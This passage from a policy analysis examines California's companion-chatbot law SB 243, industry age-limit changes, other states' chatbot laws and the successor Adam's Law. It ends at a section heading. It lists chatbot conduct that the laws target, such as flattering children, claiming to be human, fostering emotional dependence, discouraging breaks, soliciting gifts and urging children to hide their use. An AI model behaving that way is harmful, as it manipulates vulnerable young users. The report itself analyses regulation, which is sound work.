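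Most of SB 243's duties would probably remain enforceable even if Section 230 applied. Failing to provide a notice or crisis referral is the operator's own conduct, so a claim over that failure need not treat the operator as the publisher of anyone's words. The duty to prevent suicide content would be more vulnerable to a Section 230 challenge.

Social media companies have a more natural claim to Section 230 protection, because their feeds mostly contain other people's posts. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that the three companies are using both Section 230 and the First Amendment against AB 1709, a California law that prohibits social media platforms from offering certain features, including personalised feeds, to children under 16.

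### The December 2025 executive order

President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 243 took effect. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

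Under the order, the draft law for Congress must not propose overriding "otherwise lawful" state protections for children. This exception applies only to the draft law, so it does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law. Only part of SB 243 clearly fits the exception, since the suicide protocol and the general notice that the chatbot is not human also protect adults.

The order did not invalidate SB 243, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Overriding it would take an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation. Six months later, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that many states had continued to regulate AI.

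### Proposals in Congress

In 2026, Congress considered several ways to override state AI laws, but it is not known to have passed any by early December. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states setting their own rules for children in the absence of federal ones.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the draft covered state laws on AI development. SB 243 regulates offering chatbots, not developing them, so California would have had a good argument that the draft didn't cover SB 243.

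Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the White House was negotiating a broader deal that month, offering to support federal age verification and the proposed Kids Online Safety Act if Congress would block state AI laws. Depending on its exceptions, such a deal could have removed state rules on chatbots while leaving children with some federal protection. Stan, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September Senate draft that would also have overridden state AI laws while creating a duty of care for AI companies.

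*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three newer major bills on the most advanced AI models, none of which would override stronger state laws. One is a revised bill from Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft. These bills are not mainly about companion chatbots, and passing one would leave SB 243 largely as it is.

### Challenges to SB 243 and Adam's Law

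As of early December 2026, no known lawsuit seeks to strike down either law. Technology companies have focused their challenges on social media laws instead. NetChoice has sued over AB 56, and Meta, Google and TikTok each sued over AB 1709 in the first week of November. The three companies want judges to block AB 1709 before it takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

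The companies have not explained why they did not sue over SB 243, but the law gives them less reason to do so. Legislators removed the bill's ban on unpredictable rewards, which was probably the provision most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and some industry groups eventually supported the bill. A company can also wait and raise its constitutional objections as a defence if an injured user sues.

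Recent court decisions may also have made a challenge less attractive. In June 2026, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's social media restrictions for minors. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, presents that ruling as a victory for moral panic. In September, a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But companies still sued over AB 1709 after these decisions, so the rulings can be only part of the explanation.

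Adam's Law is a more likely target for a lawsuit. Committee staff defended the July 2026 version as applying mostly to "narrow specified abhorrent content" that could already get an adult into legal trouble for saying it to a child. That description fits encouraging self-harm, but the same version also restricted "excessively sycophantic" replies, and adults rarely face liability for flattering a child. No suit had been filed as of December 2026, more than six months before most of the law applies. This is weak evidence that none will come, because the companies challenged AB 1709 only about two months before its start date.

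## What changed in the law's first year

Between September 2025 and January 2026, OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta each announced limits on what teenagers could do with their chatbots. Most of the limits went further than SB 243 required. The companies were also facing lawsuits, a federal inquiry and pressure from state attorneys general, so it is hard to say how much of the change SB 243 caused, though its influence on other states' laws is clearer.

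### What the largest companies did

#### Character.AI

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these chats to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks, according to a company statement quoted in Nolan (2025), *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company also announced a new system for checking ages.

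SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban would affect about two million of the app's 20 million users. That figure probably leaves out minors who lied about their age.

Teenagers kept access to part of Character.ai. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the replacement for chat as a visual story in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, also gives 25 November as the date when under-18s lost open-ended chat.

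Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". She told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. She also worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on a character. She pointed out that adults would still have the features that encourage dependence.

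#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its main changes on 16 September 2025, about three weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it would put teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when these conflicted. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the plan's two main parts as new parental controls and software to estimate a user's age.

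OpenAI began rolling out the age estimates to ChatGPT's consumer accounts on 20 January 2026. According to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates age from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the account seems to belong to someone under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra filters to material such as sexual or violent role-play, depictions of self-harm and unhealthy dieting. An adult misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

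Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if it detects acute distress.

Estimating age can catch teenagers who lie about their birthday on a sign-up form. But OpenAI has to analyse every user's behaviour, and its January statement gives no error rates. The company also had a commercial reason to separate adults from children. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI planned to give adults access to some previously restricted content.

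#### Meta

Meta offers AI characters on Instagram and its other apps, as well as a general-purpose assistant. On 17 October 2025, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off a teenager's one-on-one chats with characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. Teenagers could already use only a limited set of characters, on subjects such as sport and education. Earlier that year, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta told *Fortune* that the reported examples were inaccurate and no longer in its guidelines.

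On 23 January 2026, before the new controls arrived, Meta said it would stop teenagers everywhere from using AI characters while it built a new version. The pause covered users who had given a teenager's birthday and those Meta's software identified as likely teenagers. Meta updated the statement in April but did not announce the characters' return.

Meta left its assistant available to teenagers, with default protections. This limits what the pause can achieve, because lonely teenagers can confide in the assistant too.

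### Smaller companion apps

Smaller companies seem to have changed much less, and they make most of the products on the market. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of companion apps, cites a count of 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022.

In a review published in June, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) examined dozens of companion and role-play sites. Many claimed to have strong safety policies but asked for no verifiable proof of age, and often users only had to tick a box. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Some sites had a very small team or a single developer, who may have little money for age checks or legal advice.

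Australia's regulator reached a similar conclusion about better-known services in its March 2026 report on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had robust age verification, and they relied largely on the age users gave, according to *Australian Report Warns AI Companion Chatbots Expose Children to Harmful Content* (Werner, 2026). Some of the evidence about Character.AI may predate its new age checks. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* adds that the regulator found failures to direct users to crisis support after they mentioned self-harm, and that Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated moderation staff.

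Both investigations took place outside the United States, so they do not show whether a particular app broke SB 243. Weak age checks would not break the law, because it does not require age checks. A missing crisis referral could be a violation if the app served users in California.

App store ratings are not much of a barrier either. The advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io collected store data on 4,346 companion and character apps. PPC Land's *Deepsee buyers lose age ratings on 60% of 4,346 AI companion apps* reports that 2,589 of them had a rating that allowed minors (Teen or lower on Google Play, or 12+ or lower on Apple's App Store). A stricter rating may not help if nobody enforces it. In the PolyBuzz lawsuit, a mother alleges that her nine-year-old used an app rated 17+.

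### Whether the notices and age limits appear

No one appears to have published a test of whether companion apps display the notices SB 243 requires. The law doesn't require anyone to check, since the legislature cut the independent audits from the bill. Researchers have instead tested other protections for children.

- ParentsTogether Action, a family advocacy group, had adults spend 50 hours talking to Character.AI's characters through accounts registered to children. ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported a pattern of harmful behaviour. The test took place before the ban, so it is a baseline for measuring the ban's effect, but no one seems to have repeated it.
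- KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* describes a test of 11 AI products on their default settings, with testers using each one as a 10- or 15-year-old would. The best grade was a single B, and the lowest was an E.
- Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. During deliberately high-risk conversations, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but the result suggests that parents should not rely on them.

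The method used in *Playing Games with My Heart* could test SB 243 more directly. Researchers recorded themselves using five popular companion apps and labelled what appeared on the screen. They found many manipulative design features, game-like rewards and erotic content. To check SB 243's notices, a researcher in California could open an account with a 15-year-old's birth date, look for the AI disclosure and the suitability warning, and then chat for more than three hours to see whether a break reminder appeared. This would be cheap and not need the company's cooperation.

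Testing what happens when a child lies about their age would be harder. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) distinguishes between asking users their age, estimating it from their behaviour or face, and verifying it with evidence such as an identity document. A tester can easily see whether an app asks, but testing the estimates requires accounts that behave convincingly like a teenager's over a long period.

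### How much credit SB 243 deserves

The case for crediting SB 243 is strongest for the suicide protocols that operators have published, because the law requires publication and at least one small app wrote its page with the law in mind. The case is weaker for the changes for minors, which the table compares with what SB 243 required.

| Company and change | Announced | What SB 243 required |
|---|---|---|
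| Character.AI: a reminder after an hour of chat, for all users | Late 2024 | A reminder every three hours, for known minors |
| OpenAI: parental controls and age estimation | 16 September 2025 | Neither |
| Meta: parental controls over AI characters | 17 October 2025 | Nothing similar |
| Character.AI: no open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | Nothing similar |
| OpenAI: filters on sexual role-play for suspected minors | 20 January 2026 | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging, for known minors |
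| Meta: no AI characters for teenagers | 23 January 2026 | Nothing similar |

Character.AI added the hourly reminder described in TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* before Senator Padilla introduced SB 243.

#### Other pressures on the companies

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, affect children. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, so the companies had to answer, but it did not accuse them of breaking the law.

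On 28 October two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company must have been planning its ban for more than a day, though it may have known that such a bill was coming.

In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to several large AI developers. According to the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis, they called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", meaning designs that impair people's ability to make their own choices. The wording matters because attorneys general can already sue companies over deceptive or unfair practices, while SB 243 has no rule against flattery. The letter came too late to influence what OpenAI and Character.AI announced in the autumn, but it could have influenced the decisions of January 2026.

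#### Which explanation fits best

Newsom signed SB 243 sixteen days before Character.AI announced its ban. The company attributed the ban to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, "even when content controls work perfectly". Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it would eventually have made the change anyway, according to Deccan Herald's *No oversharing Character.AI bans teens out of chatrooms as lawsuits pile up*. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* (2025) instead links the decision to the group's own lawsuit, later suits and investigations by attorneys general. Both accounts are self-interested, but neither credits mainly SB 243.

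Cost is another reason to doubt that SB 243 was the main cause. Character.AI could have complied by adding notices and stronger filters for known minors, which would have been much cheaper than turning away a tenth of its users. SB 243 may still have contributed, since it lets injured users sue and most of its duties toward minors matter little if minors cannot chat. But no California law required the company to ban open-ended chat for minors, and Newsom had just vetoed AB 1064, partly because it might lead to a total ban for them.

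OpenAI announced its plan to estimate users' ages five days after the legislature's final vote on SB 243 and before Newsom signed it. The Raine lawsuit is a better explanation for the plan than SB 243, because the lawsuit was about a teenager's use of ChatGPT. SB 243's knowledge test gave OpenAI a reason not to estimate ages.

Meta announced its pause on teen access to AI characters three weeks after SB 243 took effect, but the pause applied worldwide. Meta said it wanted the new parental controls to apply to the new version of its characters. It was also due to go to trial in Los Angeles the following week over its apps' alleged harms to children, according to Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026).

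The companies mostly changed their products nationally or worldwide, so researchers cannot measure the effects of the changes by comparing teenagers in California with those in other states. The dates and content of the changes suggest that lawsuits and publicity did more to prompt them than SB 243 did.

SB 243 could matter more if a company later reverses its voluntary changes. Character.AI was in bankruptcy by October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for assets including the app and users' chat histories. A buyer could readmit teenagers to open-ended chat, but in California it would still need a suicide protocol and would have to give known minors the required notices. SB 243 has no rule on what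 happens to the chat histories.

### Chatbot laws in other states

Many states passed chatbot laws in 2026. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) counted 11 states with such laws by June, including California and New York, which had acted in 2025. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 laws in 15 states, using a broader definition that includes mental health chatbots. By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's updated tracker showed about 126 bills introduced in 37 states during the year.

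Washington and Oregon passed the laws that are easiest to compare with SB 243, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The table draws on Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, for statutory wording and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* for enforcement.

| | California, SB 243 | Oregon, SB 1546 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | Chatbots that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Human-like chatbots able to sustain a relationship, except narrow school tools |
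| When rules for minors apply | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows or has reason to believe it | Operator knows it, or the chatbot is directed to minors |
| Reminders to minors | Every three hours, with a break prompt | Every three hours, with a break prompt | At the start and every hour, without a break prompt |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages, with no fixed minimum |

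Washington's definition closely follows California's but omits "social needs", the phrase TechNet's coalition found unclear. Oregon's definition is closer to New York's. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, so a court may triple the damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

Oregon's and Washington's rules on age address the main weakness in SB 243's knowledge test. In Oregon, an operator that ignores a user's comments about eighth grade may still have "reason to believe" that the user is a child. In Washington, an operator whose chatbot is aimed at minors cannot avoid the rules by not asking about age, although the law does not define "directed to minors".

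According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii also chose hourly reminders for minors. Under Washington's rule, a teenager who uses an app for five hours a day in two equal sittings would see six notices: one at the start of each sitting and two more during it. In California, the same teenager would see no break reminders if the operator timed each sitting separately. But if reminders can distress isolated users, hourly ones could do so more often.

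Washington, Connecticut, Georgia, Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island also require a notice to all users at least every three hours. California's legislators removed a similar rule from SB 243 in September 2025.

#### Rules on how chatbots behave

Washington and Oregon also regulate how chatbots treat minors, which California stopped pursuing when it deleted SB 243's limits on engagement tactics. Oregon restricts rewards meant to prolong use and prohibits replies that simulate emotional dependence. Washington restricts more tactics, including praising users excessively, imitating a romantic relationship, discouraging breaks, isolating users from family and encouraging gifts.

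Washington and Oregon also have rules that address gaps in SB 243. Washington requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, while in California a character can still make that claim despite the on-screen notice. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide how a chatbot responds when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but it does not specify the response. Both states' rules on sexual content cover suggestive text as well as images.

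The Future of Privacy Forum criticises several of these rules as vague. Washington's law prohibits encouraging a child to keep information from "trusted adults" but doesn't define the term, which could cause problems when a child is being abused at home. The protocol it requires must also cover eating disorders, so a cautious company might block ordinary nutrition advice. Despite these problems, the trials on attachment support regulating chatbots' behaviour more than they support adding notices.

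Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) objects more broadly in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that differing state laws will complicate compliance without protecting children much. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. She opposes age verification, content restrictions and outright bans, which she says come from social media regulation and did not work there.

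Complying with different laws is likely to cost small companies the most. A large company can reduce its costs by applying the strictest rule everywhere, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects that some may adopt hourly notices for all users. Teenagers in California could then see a notice every hour because of a law passed in Washington.

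## How Adam's Law replaces the rules for minors

When Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, he promised to work with legislators on another chatbot bill in 2026. By the second week of January, two proposals were under way: a ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, and SB 300, Padilla's bill to tighten SB 243. Neither became law. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September, took much of its structure from the ballot measure.

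### The ballot measure

Campaigners in California can put a proposed law to voters if they collect enough signatures. OpenAI and Common Sense Media had each planned a measure on children and chatbots. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026), while Common Sense Media's included new bans on children using certain AI systems. If voters approved both, the one with more "yes" votes would win.

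On 9 January the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have amended the state constitution. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the act would have required companies to establish users' ages, banned targeted advertising to children and stopped companies from sharing children's data without a parent's consent. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the merged text, said it would also prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* points out that the partnership was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored.

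The campaign needed 546,651 valid signatures to reach the November ballot. One critic told LAist that if voters approved the measure, legislators could change it only by a two-thirds vote, which might leave the rules out of date as the technology developed. Adam's Law later passed both houses by much more than two-thirds, so this threshold would not have prevented every change. But companies could have blocked a stricter rule by persuading far fewer legislators than they would need to under a simple majority. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, also objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

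OpenAI had dropped its plan to go ahead with the measure by 12 February, when the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) welcomed the decision in a joint statement with Encode AI. EPIC and its allies still wrote to OpenAI in March asking it to withdraw the measure completely. In August, Assembly staff described the effort as paused, with the campaign's committee still open.

### What became of SB 300

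SB 300 began in 2025 as a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest. On 5 January 2026 Padilla replaced its contents with changes to section 22602(c), which contains SB 243's three duties toward known minors. Operators would have had to "prevent" sexually explicit output to these users, instead of taking reasonable measures against it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) that an operator would have been liable for such output regardless of its precautions.

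The bill's text referred to "actual knowledge" that a user was a minor, but the official summary printed with it said "constructive knowledge". This mismatch may be why the state's paediatricians misread the bill.

SB 300 passed the Senate 38-0 in January and cleared its last Assembly committee 13-0 on 13 August. On 30 August, Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, according to the history published with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. It never became law, so there are no competing versions of section 22602(c) to reconcile. The record includes no reason for the move, but an obvious one is that the bill that became Adam's Law proposed by then to delete section 22602(c), which would have left SB 300 with nothing to amend.

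### How two bills became one

Padilla introduced that bill, SB 1119, on 17 February, when it was only a single sentence of intent. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) says both bills built on the ballot measure's framework of age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy rules and audits. The committee passed AB 2023 by 13 votes to 2. By mid-August, however, staff expected SB 1119 to move forward instead, and Wicks and Bauer-Kahan had become its joint authors.

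#### Child-safety groups

Most child-safety groups supported SB 1119, but some wanted it to go further. CFT, a teachers' union, asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* records that the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego opposed the bill at its first hearing. By July the Institute offered to support the bill if its authors borrowed from a New York bill based on AB 1064. Parent Collective, a parents' group, took the same position in July but was listed as an opponent by the final vote.

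Legislators added a rule against simulated romance, but Adam's Law still allows a chatbot to act as a child's friend. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked them to ban unpredictable rewards, a provision that was removed from SB 243 in September 2025, but they did not.

#### Industry

TechNet argued that the bill was premature because there was no evidence yet of how well SB 243 worked. The evidence was missing partly because the September 2025 amendments had removed the audits and postponed the first annual reports. According to TechNet's letter, legislators removed the audits "following industry engagement" about costs and the disclosure of confidential information.

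TechNet's more useful complaint was that operators would have had two sets of notices for minors, two crisis protocols and two definitions of prohibited sexual material, with no guidance on how they fitted together. Committee staff suggested that Padilla align the laws. The 17 August amendments did so by deleting section 22602(c). This removed the overlap in notices and sexual content but left the two crisis protocols.

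The bill's text changed in other ways that industry had sought between July and the final vote:

- Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful replies, the standard SB 243 used, where the earlier text required measures that actually prevented them.
- A rule against disproportionate praise or flattery replaced one against "excessively sycophantic" replies, which the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called subjective.
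- The final text does not mention punitive damages or count each missed notice as a separate violation.
- Risk assessments are due before a new or substantially modified chatbot's release, not every year.

The trade associations still opposed the bill on 31 August, but OpenAI supported it. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, worked with the bill's three authors in negotiations that sometimes grew heated. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were equally involved.

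An operator that excludes children avoids most of the new duties, but it must still determine users' ages and, from July 2027, publicly describe how it does so. Forlini also writes that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18, which is an overstatement.

The Assembly passed the bill 69-4 on 31 August, and the Senate agreed to the final text 39-0 the same day. Newsom signed it on 10 September. It is one of 13 new laws on children and technology that LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) covers.

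### What the law deletes, keeps and adds

The table is based on the enacted text published by GovBuddy. The new duties listed for children, except age determination, apply to operators that allow child users.

| Change to California law | Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Telling known minors that they are talking to AI | 1 January 2027 |
| Deleted | Break reminder for known minors every three hours | 1 January 2027 |
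| Deleted | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct urging, for known minors | 1 January 2027 |
| Kept | Notice that a chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Already in force |
| Kept | Suicide protocol for users of all ages | Already in force |
| Kept | Warning that companions may not suit some minors | Already in force |
| Kept | SB 243's right to sue | Already in force |
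| Kept | Annual reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Determining users' ages, or giving everyone the child protections | 1 January 2027 |
| Added | Risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Memory and push notifications off by default | 1 July 2027 |
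| Added | Reasonable measures against simulated romance, excessive flattery and other harmful replies | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Extra steps when a child is at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Limits on advertising and on the use of children's data | 1 July 2027 |
| Added | Independent audits every two years | First due by 1 January 2029, or 2032 for smaller companies |

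#### Time limits and memory

SB 243's break reminder left the user free to keep talking. Under Adam's Law, the chatbot must stop after an hour of continuous use, or after two hours in a day, unless a parent has changed the limit. A child whose account is not linked to a parent's cannot change it. The law does not specify how long a pause ends a session, so a child might start another hour almost immediately. The daily limit is much harder to avoid on one company's products, because it covers all the companion chatbots that the operator controls, but it does not stop a child from moving to another company's app.

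The limits will also affect schoolwork, as TechNet warned, because the law makes no exception for it. A student who spends two hours revising with ChatGPT could lose access for the rest of the day unless a parent has raised the limit. TechNet's objection is reasonable, since the evidence of harm mostly concerns personal conversations. But an operator would find it difficult to limit only those conversations, because a student can do homework and confide in the chatbot in the same chat.

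Operators must also disable "persistent conversational memory", meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones. The July draft would have required them to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours, but the final law does not. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from weakening. These controls must prevent the chatbot from using memory to extend conversations on risky topics, or use other methods supported by research, such as limits on long conversations.

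#### What a chatbot may say to a child

Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of reply that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship between the child and the chatbot:

- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
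- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

These rules address the main weakness of SB 243's notices, because a character should no longer contradict the label by telling a child that it is human. They also regulate behaviour that builds attachment, which Kirk and colleagues found could affect users even when they knew they were talking to AI. Deciding when ordinary kindness becomes encouragement to rely on the chatbot is difficult. A reply such as "You can always talk to me" might comfort a distressed child, but it might also break the rule if the operator had not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

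The new rule on sexual content uses the legal category of "obscene matter", which can include writing, so it covers some text that SB 243's rule on images did not cover. But the legal test for obscenity is hard to meet, and it excludes work with serious literary or artistic value. For role-play with a teenager, the rule against simulated romance will probably matter more, since it applies even when nothing explicit happens.

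#### What happens in a crisis

SB 243's suicide protocol still protects users of all ages. Adam's Law adds a requirement for children. If the operator judges a threat of suicide or self-harm to be credible and imminent, it must alert a linked parent (unless that could expose the child to serious harm), offer the child a quick, direct connection to a crisis line such as the national 988 service, or do both.

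Earlier drafts required operators to notify a linked parent within 24 hours, and later within 12. The final law lets the operator choose the crisis line instead. This gives some protection to a child who would be in danger if a parent found out, but it also means an operator need not warn a parent before a suicide attempt.

If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep, for at least three years, any conversations that show self-harm or a risk of it, as it must after warning a parent about an imminent threat. These records could help a family prove what the chatbot said, but the duty to keep them applies only once the operator recognises the danger or learns of the harm.

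#### Audits

Adam's Law restores the independent audits that legislators cut from SB 243. Auditors must report whether an operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The full report stays confidential, but the operator must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the Attorney General. The audit section has two versions with the same deadlines, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

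The Civil Justice Association of California, a business group, argued that auditors could not judge how a chatbot affects children when researchers still disagree about the effects of technology. This objection to the final text is weak because an auditor can check whether the time limits work or whether an operator tested its crisis protocol without resolving that disagreement.

A bigger problem is that operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The first audits will therefore cover large companies such as Google and Meta, while most small companion apps, which have changed least since SB 243 passed, could avoid them for five more years.

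### How operators will determine age

Under SB 243, an operator could reduce its duties by not asking users how old they were. Adam's Law largely removes this incentive. An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the child protections to everyone. Under the second option, it can relax the default limits on time, memory and notifications only if it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult. Most companies will probably prefer to determine age, since few would want to cut adults off after two hours.

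For apps, the main method is an age signal from the user's device. The Digital Age Assurance Act, which California passed in 2025 and amended on the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, creates this system. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it works in four steps:

1. An adult, or the child's parent, enters the age or birth date of a device's main user when setting up an account on its operating system.
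2. The operating system assigns the user to one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the age group from the operating system or the app store.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age group, even if it ignores the signal.

The signal also applies when the user logs in to the same service's website from that device. If a developer has its own clear and convincing information about the user's age, such as an age that a parent supplied on a family account, it must use that information instead. For example, if the phone's signal is for an adult but the parent's account lists the user as 14, the app should treat the user as 14.

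The system shares very little personal information, because an app receives an age group instead of a birth date or identity document. But nobody has to prove the age they enter. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone could enter a false birth date, and the app would receive a signal that the user is an adult. The signal also describes the device's main user, so it may be wrong when a child borrows a parent's tablet. A developer that makes a good-faith effort to comply with the Digital Age Assurance Act is not liable under it for a wrong signal.

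Someone who uses a chatbot only through a web browser may have no signal. An early version of the 2026 amendments would have included browsers and websites as direct recipients of the signal, but legislators removed them. When there is no signal, Adam's Law uses the standard from California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, under which a company must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor.

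The Attorney General proposed rules for that standard in May 2026 and was due to finish them by the end of the year. Eichen and Leong explain that the draft allows facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic checks that reveal only whether someone is a minor. It does not let companies rely on users stating their own age. The result is uneven because a teenager with a false birth date on their phone might get into an app as an adult, while an adult using a browser might have to scan their face.

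Operating system providers have until 1 July 2027 to offer age entry on devices set up before January 2027, and developers have until the same date to request age signals for many apps already installed. Operators may therefore have to use the browser standard for many app users too during the first half of 2027.

### Penalties and private lawsuits

Adam's Law gives public prosecutors explicit enforcement powers, which SB 243 does not. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. An operator that left the daily limit off for 10,000 children could face a penalty of up to $50 million if it did so negligently, or $150 million if it did so intentionally. Only the Attorney General can also seek an injunction under this part of the law.

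Families have a narrower right to sue. A child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue only if the child has suffered "actual harm", and only over violations of the rules on crises, usage safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful replies. They cannot use Adam's Law to sue over a missing risk assessment, an inadequate age check or the sale of a child's data.

The law also sets minimums for some kinds of harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A child who spent $60 on gifts that a chatbot requested could not sue over the money under Adam's Law. If the child had spent $1,500, they could recover that and legal fees, but not SB 243's fixed damages.

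People can still sue under SB 243 for violations of its surviving duties, and the remedies in the two laws are cumulative. If a missing crisis referral injures a child, the family may be able to sue under both laws, although a court would be unlikely to compensate them twice for the same loss. TechNet warned that this arrangement would produce "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation". The thresholds for financial and emotional harm make that less likely, and private plaintiffs cannot base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a violation of Adam's Law.

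### The gap in the first half of 2027

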